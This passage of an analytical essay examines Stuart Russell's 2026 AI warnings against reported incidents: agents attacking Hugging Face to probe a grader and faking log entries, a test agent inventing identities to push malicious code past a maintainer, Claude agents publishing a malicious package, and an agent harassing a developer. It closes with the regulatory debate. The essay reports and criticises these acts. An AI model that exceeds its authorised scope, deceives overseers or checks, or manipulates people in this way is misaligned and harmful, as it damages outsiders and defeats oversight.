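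The Decoder reports that the operator denies commissioning the attack or reading it before it appeared. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials before and after it suggest that a "not" is missing.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", a text file that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session to learn how to behave. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to call things out, champion free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The file contained nothing about revenge or attacking critics. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite this file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, so the agent may have written them itself.

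Russell's sentence is therefore probably true if it means that nobody ordered this attack. But a person had told the agent to publish a blog and answer objections without asking, and a person may have told it not to back down. Summerfield and colleagues criticised laboratory studies that ordered models to reach a goal "at all costs", and "Don't stand down" could have had a similar effect on this agent.

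Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it and no agent existed. Much of his evidence comes from the account's activity record. He found that the account had worked for 59 hours without a real break and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but much weaker evidence about whether someone sent the program a one-line order, since the operator could have messaged it at any time. The operator is still anonymous, and no outsider has seen the agent's private logs.

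Russell spoke no later than 19 February, when the operator's statement was at most a few days old. In the post he wrote before the statement appeared, Shambaugh, the victim, said it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. Russell presented it as a fact that the operator had not. Shambaugh later had more evidence and put the probability of this at 75 percent.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether a person directed the agent. In his view, either anyone can now use an agent to harass strangers easily and untraceably, or agents do it by themselves, and both are bad for other maintainers. The difference matters a lot for Russell's argument, because an agent that someone uses as a weapon is still under that person's control.

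The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then admitted that AI had generated them. This fits another of Russell's worries, that people will rely on AI systems for work the systems cannot do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, five months after the Paris speech, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They reached private code and several private database records. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until it checked, and it disclosed their role a week after Hugging Face reported the hack. *Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore*, from The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, adds that OpenAI's investigation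 found attempts to break into four other companies.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

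The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by using one specified flaw, and was warned that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the permitted method.

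Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in an internal store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had soon worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so any of them could have submitted the answer and passed.

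Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Ethical objections occasionally had some effect. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR searched the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did.

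The agents also worked on ways to deceive the grader they imagined. At least 7% of the records contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the faked entries METR found were small trials, and the agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

#### OpenAI's part in it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. METR's findings support this explanation of the motive, but it does not excuse the conduct, because the instructions ruled out the shortcuts the agents were attempting.

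OpenAI also had earlier warning. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. On 26 June one agent gained administrator access to the package store, and on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and let experiments restart the next day. By 8 July agents were sending each other messages again.

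Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents re-creating the board after OpenAI deleted it. The agents in METR's records were newly launched, not the original ones regrouping, and the one that started the main board seems to have had the idea independently. Deleting one board therefore did little to prevent the next, because new agents in the same position were likely to have the same idea.

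CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded it had suffered a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and METR thinks these would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the incident. However, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and guardrails on public products don't protect against a model that a company runs internally without them.

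#### What the investigators could not settle

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The omissions matter because METR had called for root cause investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account for answers to these questions.

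The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. METR did not catch Sol lying but says that it might not have noticed. The main counts are probably sound, since they rest on the original messages rather than on Sol's summaries. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain, because a misleading summary would have hidden such attempts.

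One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

### The Institute's test reaches a real project

Later in July, an agent again put pressure on a maintainer of free software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

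In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people in charge, invented several online identities and used them to urge a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

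In one respect, this conduct was worse than anything in METR's findings. This agent tried to fool a person and continued after the person objected, while the agents at Hugging Face mostly tried to fool automatic checks. But it was less of an escape, because the institute had given the agents internet access and none of them tried to break out of their sandbox.

The institute accepts part of the blame. It ran the models with the developers' hacking filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid manipulating people, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring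 picked up unusual traffic.

In some runs, agents behaved this way even with correct instructions and a task they could solve, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior. When it published the report, the institute was unsure how far the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions, and the company told Scientific American that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic said the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing tests.

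### Whose failure was it?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were grouping these incidents together although different things had gone wrong. A comparison of the conditions supports his complaint. The last row covers the four break-ins by Claude during misconfigured tests, which Anthropic (2026) examined in detail.

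| Case | How the agent reached outsiders | Hacking filters | Instructions that bore on its conduct | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | The operator gave it accounts and a blog | Not relevant | "Don't be an asshole" | The target |
| Hugging Face | The agents found a way out | Off | Use only the specified flaw | The target |
| AISI's test | AISI allowed internet access | Off | No ban on approaching or deceiving outsiders | AISI, about three days later |
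| Four Claude cases | Testers left a connection open by mistake | Off | No limits on which systems to attack | Anthropic, searching old records |

Only the Hugging Face agents both broke out of their isolation and ignored an explicit limit. The agents in AISI's test and in Anthropic's four cases did things that nobody had forbidden, but that any sensible employee would have known not to do. Martin thinks the tests shared one failing, that nobody was monitoring them.

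Scientific American also spoke to two researchers who disagreed about the expression "going rogue". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described the incidents as "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She argued that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions that made the harm possible, and that people who deliberately arm agents are the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, replied in effect that the agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. He said developers still can't prevent this, even though they stand to lose billions if their products behave this way.

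Mitchell's description fits the AISI test better than the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked its agents to hack one program by one route, and they attacked a different company. But she is right that people made each decision to remove a filter or leave a run unwatched, and that a company could have reversed those decisions without any advance in AI research. Hobbhahn's point concerns the problem that would remain, since containing a badly behaved agent does not correct its behavior.

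Anthropic's changing account of its own cases lends Hobbhahn some support. In July the company said the cases were closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

In the case that worried the company most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. It became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way, because it identified its target as a real company but treated it, almost without question, as part of the exercise. When the researchers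 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

An accidental internet connection let these models reach strangers' systems, but it does not explain why one of them kept attacking as the signs that the systems were real grew stronger.

### How often does this happen?

By the end of July 2026, incidents had shown that AI agents can escape their test environments and can deceive people outside invented companies. Estimating how often this happens is much harder, because it requires knowing both how many incidents occurred and how many chances there were for them to occur.

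AISI's figures look the easiest to convert. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could have led to several more. All the figures also come from a hacking test without filters, which few customers will ever run.

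Anthropic's search suggests there have been very few such incidents. Its staff scanned about 481 million records, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review and ended with the same four incidents. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because the great majority of those runs probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone. Incidents can also easily escape notice. Anthropic's earlier scan of 141,000 records missed the fourth one, in which a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

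That break-in happened in January 2026. In February, Russell cited an angry blog post and some odd emails as evidence for his warning in New Delhi. Anthropic already had the record of an AI agent getting into strangers' computers, but did not find it until August.

The counts so far include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack through the victim, and Anthropic began its review because of what had happened to OpenAI. Developers that looked less carefully or disclosed less would appear to have better-behaved models.

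Ordinary use is harder still to assess. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks the faults it found are unlikely to appear in ordinary use. But The Stepback mentions an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled someone else's place. This case and the attack on Shambaugh suggest that milder versions do occur when people use agents for everyday errands, though nobody has measured how often.

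### The cases beside the laboratory results

The incidents match the laboratory work most closely on cheating. In tests, models cheat when a task is hard and they must pass an automatic check to succeed. Both conditions held at ExploitGym.

The attack also spread in a similar way to cheating in Vaid's experiment, where agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the rest. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Among the 533 already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Part of this gap comes from selection, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. But METR's excerpts show agents giving their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own, as one would expect from Vaid's results.

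The evidence that clear instructions help is more mixed. In the laboratory, clear wording removed most shutdown resistance and most cheating. Opus 4.7 also responded to hints about authorisation, but the ExploitGym agents knew the rule and spent days trying to get round it. One difference is that many of them could not succeed honestly. A model may follow a clear instruction when doing so barely hinders the task, but look for a loophole when obeying guarantees failure. If so, laboratory tests with solvable tasks would overstate how well models follow instructions in real work, where people often ask for things that turn out to be impossible.

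On survival, the incidents are evidence against the dramatic interpretation of the tests that Koch reports from Russell's Munich session. At ExploitGym, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or end their runs, so that others could learn about the grader. One agent authorised such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". Another volunteer reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

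An agent that had copied the human fear of death would not be expected to do this. An agent that cares about finishing its task might do it once it believes the task is lost, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot would if the café had closed. Neither explanation fully accounts for the generosity towards other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the company had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, but METR had no mandate to investigate this. The January case is odder still, because Anthropic reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to find a way to abort its task.

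Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests also failed to predict misbehaviour on this scale, because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company has since built a simulation of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was not real. Because they were correct, the company still cannot tell what they would do in a real one.

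### What Russell made of it

The available record contains fewer comments from Russell on the summer's events than the headlines suggest. Gardels's July column in Noema Magazine, *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, opens with the Hugging Face break-in and then turns to a podcast that Russell had recorded with Nils Gilman. Gardels makes the connection himself, and none of the Russell quotes in the column mention Hugging Face.

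Russell used the phrase "loss-of-control transition" for the stage at which a system can achieve its objectives whatever people want, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". He also described an earlier point, "before that loss-of-control transition happens", when the time left until people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to work out how to keep it. He said that most of the people he talks to think this earlier point has passed. Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has now crossed the threshold of the transition itself, which is different from what Russell says in the quotations.

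This claim is more precise than his February remark that people seemed to be losing control already, but it is harder to check because nobody can measure either length of time. The July incidents suggest that capable agents arrived before companies were ready for them, which is relevant to the first, but they are little evidence of how long a solution would take.

The break-in itself was not a loss of control by Russell's definition. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and the messages METR quotes from agents that noticed are mild. One decided to wait for access to return, and another told the board that its credentials no longer worked. But a week earlier, OpenAI had believed it had dealt with the problem, and was proved wrong within two days.

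Gardels ends by hoping that Russell is wrong to think only a disaster can save us. In the passage Gardels quotes, Russell attributes this idea to an unnamed chief executive, who told him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a later catastrophe that might be irreversible. By August, The Stepback was quoting Russell himself asking whether it would take such a disaster for us to regulate AI. That summer's incidents were far smaller and, as far as anyone knows, did no serious harm.

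## How the speech was received

Few people outside the hall heard about Russell's Paris speech. The Star published the only known report, and no minister, regulator, AI company or researcher appears to have answered him by name. Many people have taken positions on similar warnings, but they were responding to other speakers or to the general argument.

### Paris and New Delhi in the press

A week earlier, at least eight outlets had run or retold the interview Russell gave AFP in New Delhi. NDTV's caption mentioned the "burgeoning backlash" against AI that he sensed, especially among younger people. The Jakarta Post printed Forster's story on 19 February, after NDTV and Bove at Fortune had covered the interview. Courthouse News, an American legal news service, carried the same story and stressed that collective action could still avert disaster.

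Other editors picked out what suited their readers. The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* put the demand that governments "pull the brakes" in its headline. Market Realist ran *Top researcher warns Big Tech's AI race is like playing 'Russian roulette'* (2026) under "Economy & Work". Gairola (2026) took the story from Barron's for *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'*, an article on the stock-market site Finviz.

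These reports all repeat one interview, so they show how widely a quotation spread but give little evidence of how many people had thought about the argument.

The setting probably explains much of the difference in coverage. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* lists 600,000 recorded participants at the New Delhi summit, compared with just over 1,000 at the 2025 Paris summit and 100 at Bletchley Park. News agencies send reporters to an event of that size. The IASEAI conference had between 800 and 1,300 people. "Russian roulette" also makes a better headline than a thought experiment about failed tests, and an editor who had run Russell's warning on Tuesday may have seen little reason to run another the following week. If The Star took its report from a news agency, other papers may well have printed it too, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

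Readers who came across Russell in February 2026 learned mostly about extinction and the motives of chief executives. His claim about test results got the least attention, though outsiders can check it far more easily.

Russell has used the image of warning lights elsewhere. According to an undated osna.fm news item, *AI Apocalypse Warning*, he told the German weekly Der Spiegel that people were ignoring all the flashing sirens, and that he considered this insane. Der Spiegel has a large readership, so more people may have come across the idea there than through the speech.

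### Accounts of the conference

The conference as a whole received one glowing review, from Forbes, which called it the most important AI governance meeting of 2026 and "the most honest three days in AI this year". Forbes contrasted it with executives networking at Davos and applauding India's ambitions, though it mistakenly placed the Indian summit in Mumbai. According to Forbes, the association's founders believed the world needed a permanent institution because occasional summits could not keep up with the technology.

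The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, an unsigned digest apparently based on the Forbes article, reports that the United States sent no meaningful delegation. It links this to American policy, which had come to favour competitiveness over international coordination on safety. It also reports that the government barred Anthropic from some official work after the company refused government demands to change its safeguards.

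The claim about the delegation is second-hand, and "meaningful" is vague: there could have been no American officials at all, or a junior one taking notes. Governments do not normally send delegations to a learned society's annual meeting. Americans were certainly there, since DFKI names Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley as one of the organisers. But Russell said policymakers should act on the signals, and most of the leading developers are American companies. If few American officials attended and the press hardly covered the speech, the people best placed to act on it probably never heard it.

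Participants' reports pass over the speech. DFKI names Bengio and Hinton among the speakers but not Russell. Omonijo's podcast recap of the day Russell spoke names Bengio in its title, *AI Safety Is Failing. Yoshua Bengio & Experts Explain Why*. This is weak evidence of indifference, since institutes write such reports to publicise their own staff and podcasters choose the best-known name for their titles.

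The reports are more useful as a record of what else people there considered urgent. On the panel that Rutgers AI Ethics Lab describes, speakers discussed political bias in language models and how AI-generated video damages human rights reporting. Tushita Jha, affiliated with a research centre in Stockholm, argued that AI research should aim to amplify people's abilities instead of building intelligent agents. Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute emphasised real-time monitoring.

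### Researchers who share the alarm

Bengio has come closest to repeating Russell's argument before an official audience. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution.

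Bengio was talking about that summer's incidents, so he could describe an attack on a real company, whereas Russell in February had asked his audience to imagine systems behaving dangerously. METR's account of the concealment at Hugging Face is milder than Bengio's, though. The faked entries METR found were small trials intended to fool an automatic grader.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, raised a different worry in lectures in Toronto that November. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his argument that an AI system working against human control could recruit human allies and exploit quarrels among governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut such a system down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether they were watching a dangerous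 AI, a government abusing its powers or a company abusing its technology.

This is a problem for anyone relying on warning signals, because they help only if people agree on what they mean. If Christiano is right, governments would do well to decide what counts as a failed test before the results become politically disputed. But his scenario requires a much more capable system than any in the 2026 incidents. The closest real case is the agent that invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer, who was not fooled.

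Christiano also said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would ever reassure him, if a system might behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. His best answer is that test awareness makes good results weaker evidence but not worthless, and that testers can look for signs of that awareness.

### Present harms first

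Many critics object that such warnings take attention away from AI's existing harms, which need it more. MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), published a year to the day before Russell spoke, welcomed the summits' turn away from the subject. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the case at length and in milder terms. It accepts that a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal could be extremely dangerous, and that developers will eventually have to solve this problem. But it argues that they have plenty of time, and that policymakers should spend most of their limited resources on more urgent risks.

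The Brookings argument depends on how far away such machines are. It said in July 2025 that larger models were bringing diminishing returns and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It also cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

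Most of this is now outdated. The time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every few months, and by November 2026 METR was describing rapid improvement in the abilities that AI research requires. The survey result has held up better, but it is a weaker objection to Russell than it seems, because he also doubted that current methods would be enough and gave the missing ideas about a 25% chance of arriving in time. He and the Brookings commentary could agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do, because he thinks a 25% chance of building something uncontrollable calls for action now.

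Brookings also describes AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. It allows for one kind of accident, in which the machine follows a wrong instruction. Its example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points, because its designers had rewarded points instead of finishing. At Hugging Face, the instructions were right. Agents had to use one specified flaw, but hundreds of them attacked another company, a case the tool comparison doesn't cover well.

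The claim about attention is harder to judge. A minister's time is limited, and time spent on extinction can't be spent on discrimination by hiring software. But outside audits, incident reports and a duty to test before release would help both a person wrongly refused a loan and someone worried about escaping agents. IASEAI was founded on that overlap, and the Brookings commentary concedes part of it by suggesting that work on today's misaligned models may yield clues to the distant problem.

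### A technology like any other

Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on Bengio's international report, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor dispute a more basic premise, that AI is a separate intelligence people must somehow contain. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published ten months before the speech, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but that AI can spread through the economy only as fast as companies, laws and habits change. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

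On this view, society will have time to find faults and correct them by familiar means, such as audits, liability and good computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do serious harm, but they object to drastic measures against speculative dangers, particularly limits on who may build AI, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an answer to Russell's example of a machine with a fixed goal. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on minor decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that stage. This assumes that people hold back systems that do badly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 even though the model had resorted to blackmail in the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the blackmail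 happened in an invented company and that customers have reported nothing like it. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but it supports their general rule less well because it lets a developer explain away a failed test.

The July break-in is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers' slow adoption of AI did not protect Hugging Face. A laboratory can use a new model on the day it is finished, so their account fits offices and hospitals better than it fits the companies that build the models. Still, Hugging Face ended the attack by ordinary means, locking the agents out, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

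### The objection to "apocalyptic" talk

In September 2026 some members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI criticised the tone of the debate. The panel advises the UN on the science, and its members took up their places in the month of Russell's speech. An AFP reporter had asked about recent statements by people who had left AI companies. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had said that one reason for leaving Anthropic was that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026) covers Coxon's statement and a similar one from a former Google DeepMind employee.

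Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should establish what they know and what they don't. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) also quotes Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, who complained that people treat AI risk either as killer robots and the end of everything or as hardly mattering. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted speakers to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that anyone who shouts can expect others to shout just as loudly.

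None of them was talking about Russell. Barral's employer sells the technology, so her call for calm is convenient as well as principled, but nobody could say that of Bengio. His speech to the Security Council, which appeared on his website two days later, called the threat unprecedented. He told CBS News much the same in November, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He evidently accepts alarm as long as the speaker makes clear which parts are established and which are inference.

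Russell's Paris argument meets that standard fairly well in one respect, because it starts from test results rather than a predicted date for the end of the world. The phrase "all those tests" falls well short of it, because models were passing some of them.

The New Delhi coverage gives Bengio's point some support. Kerala Kaumudi described the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, one of Russell's examples, as an AI "surpassing human capabilities" and acting from "a sense of revenge". Each retelling was a little more alarming than the last, and a reader who later learned about the agent's operator would have reason to distrust the next warning.

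Russell's alarming tone can be defended on the grounds that governments have not done much with more careful warnings, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which ministers already had when he spoke in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Russell's association, made a related complaint about politicians after the UN meetings in September. Its *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Nobody has measured whether frightening speeches make governments act sooner. The Security Council heard Bengio after a summer of real break-ins, which had probably done more to get its members' attention than any speaker's choice of words.

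## What Russell asks of governments, and what they have done

Russell told policymakers in Paris to act on the warning signals, but no record from that day shows what he wanted them to do. Elsewhere, he has made much the same proposals since at least 2023. He wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, governments to forbid certain behaviours, and companies to pay for the harm they cause.

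### Proof before release

He set out the first demand most fully in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more rules than AI does. In all of those industries, the provider must show that its product meets set safety criteria before selling it. Russell wrote "so be it" if an AI company could not do that.

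He also asked for a new regulatory agency, licences for developers, and a register of systems and possibly of large training runs. He did not expect this to be a heavy burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Deciding what a licensed developer has to prove is much harder than issuing licences.

Russell was still making the same demand in early 2026. In Munich he called for the "proof of safety" required of other high-stakes technologies, according to Koch's column in The New World. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* reports that in New Delhi, days before the Paris speech, he urged policymakers to define acceptable levels of risk for different consequences. That is the closest thing on record to an explanation of what he meant by "act".

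### An upper limit on risk

A regulator sets such a limit by picking a harm and the highest yearly probability of it that society will tolerate. The developer then has to show that the risk from its system stays below that limit. It could do this with a safety case, which the World Economic Forum (2025), using the British defence ministry's definition, describes as "a structured argument" backed by evidence.

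Engineers at a nuclear plant can make the argument by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose a cooling pipe fails once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. The core overheats only if all three fail, so the yearly probability is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million. An inspector can check each number against the records of real pipes and pumps, and can also ask whether the pumps share a switch. If they do, they may fail together, and the true figure could be as high as one in 100,000.

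Russell suggested limits of this kind in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He took one in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and put the limit for human extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which is consistent with a 10% risk of extinction spread over a century, or about one in 1,000 a year. He used somewhat different figures in Munich a month later. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but executives' estimates of around 10% would exceed any of these limits.

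Testing alone cannot show that a risk is this low. If a system has a failure rate of p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so n trials without a failure can rule out only rates above about 3/n at the usual 95% standard. A developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to demonstrate a rate below one in 100 million, and every trial would have to be as realistic as actual use. Even if every model had passed all of Palisade's 100,000 or so shutdown trials, that would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 33,000.

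#### "We can't calculate it"

The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to make the nuclear engineer's argument for a large AI model. A model has no pipes and pumps with known failure rates, and people deliberately search for its weak points, a threat unlike natural hazards such as earthquakes. Russell accepts both difficulties. At the January webinar he said the companies were in effect arguing that governments must not impose any requirement on risk because the companies don't know how to comply with one. According to Stellar Moments, he replied that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes.

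This is a good answer to a company that wants an exemption, but it is less useful to a regulator, who needs a way to tell which developers have met the limit. Without one, developers might file invented numbers. If the regulator rejected those, the limit would amount to a ban on all large models, including harmless ones. Russell told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would stop only the systems that threaten human existence. His "so be it" suggests that he would accept the wider ban.

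A limit could still be of some use without an exact calculation. If a developer estimates the risk at 10%, the true risk could be a thousand times lower and still exceed Russell's limit. But the executives' estimates are guesses, and a company that faced a legal limit would have a strong incentive to guess lower.

### Red lines

Russell also proposes to list things that no system may do, because "safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose system. In January 2026 his examples were a system copying itself without permission, posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. His Senate testimony had added breaking into other computer systems and defaming real people. A system that did any of these things would have to leave the market immediately, and its maker might have to pay a fine. He wanted the penalty to be frightening. "If you violate the red lines, your company is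 at risk," he told an audience, as quoted by Fortune (2023).

Red lines are also modelled on nuclear regulation, which specifies events that an operator must prevent, such as damage to the reactor core. In an essay reproduced in the blog post *red lines* (2025), Russell makes the developer responsible for ensuring that violations cannot occur. He adds that current training methods make bad responses rarer but "support no high-confidence statements". Red lines therefore still face the problem of proof, because showing that a model will never copy itself requires the same understanding, which nobody has. Their advantage is that outsiders can recognise a breach when it happens. Different red lines can also have different tolerances, and Russell has suggested that one case of impersonation a month might be acceptable.

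The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the scheme. Russell's 2023 list included breaking into other systems, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so there was nothing to withdraw from the market. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio asked more broadly that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy.

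Russell proposes enforcing the rules through chips that run a program only if it carries a proof that it meets them, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. He favors hardware because anyone can copy software for free, while making advanced chips takes tens of thousands of engineers and equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The engineers he consulted were "reasonably optimistic", Stellar Moments reports. However, no developer can yet write such a proof for a large model.

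An international campaign now calls for red lines on AI, and Russell's Berkeley centre is one of its three organisers. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) announced the campaign on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and a few senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That December, more than 140 officials, executives and researchers met in London to build on the call, according to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (The Future Society, 2026).

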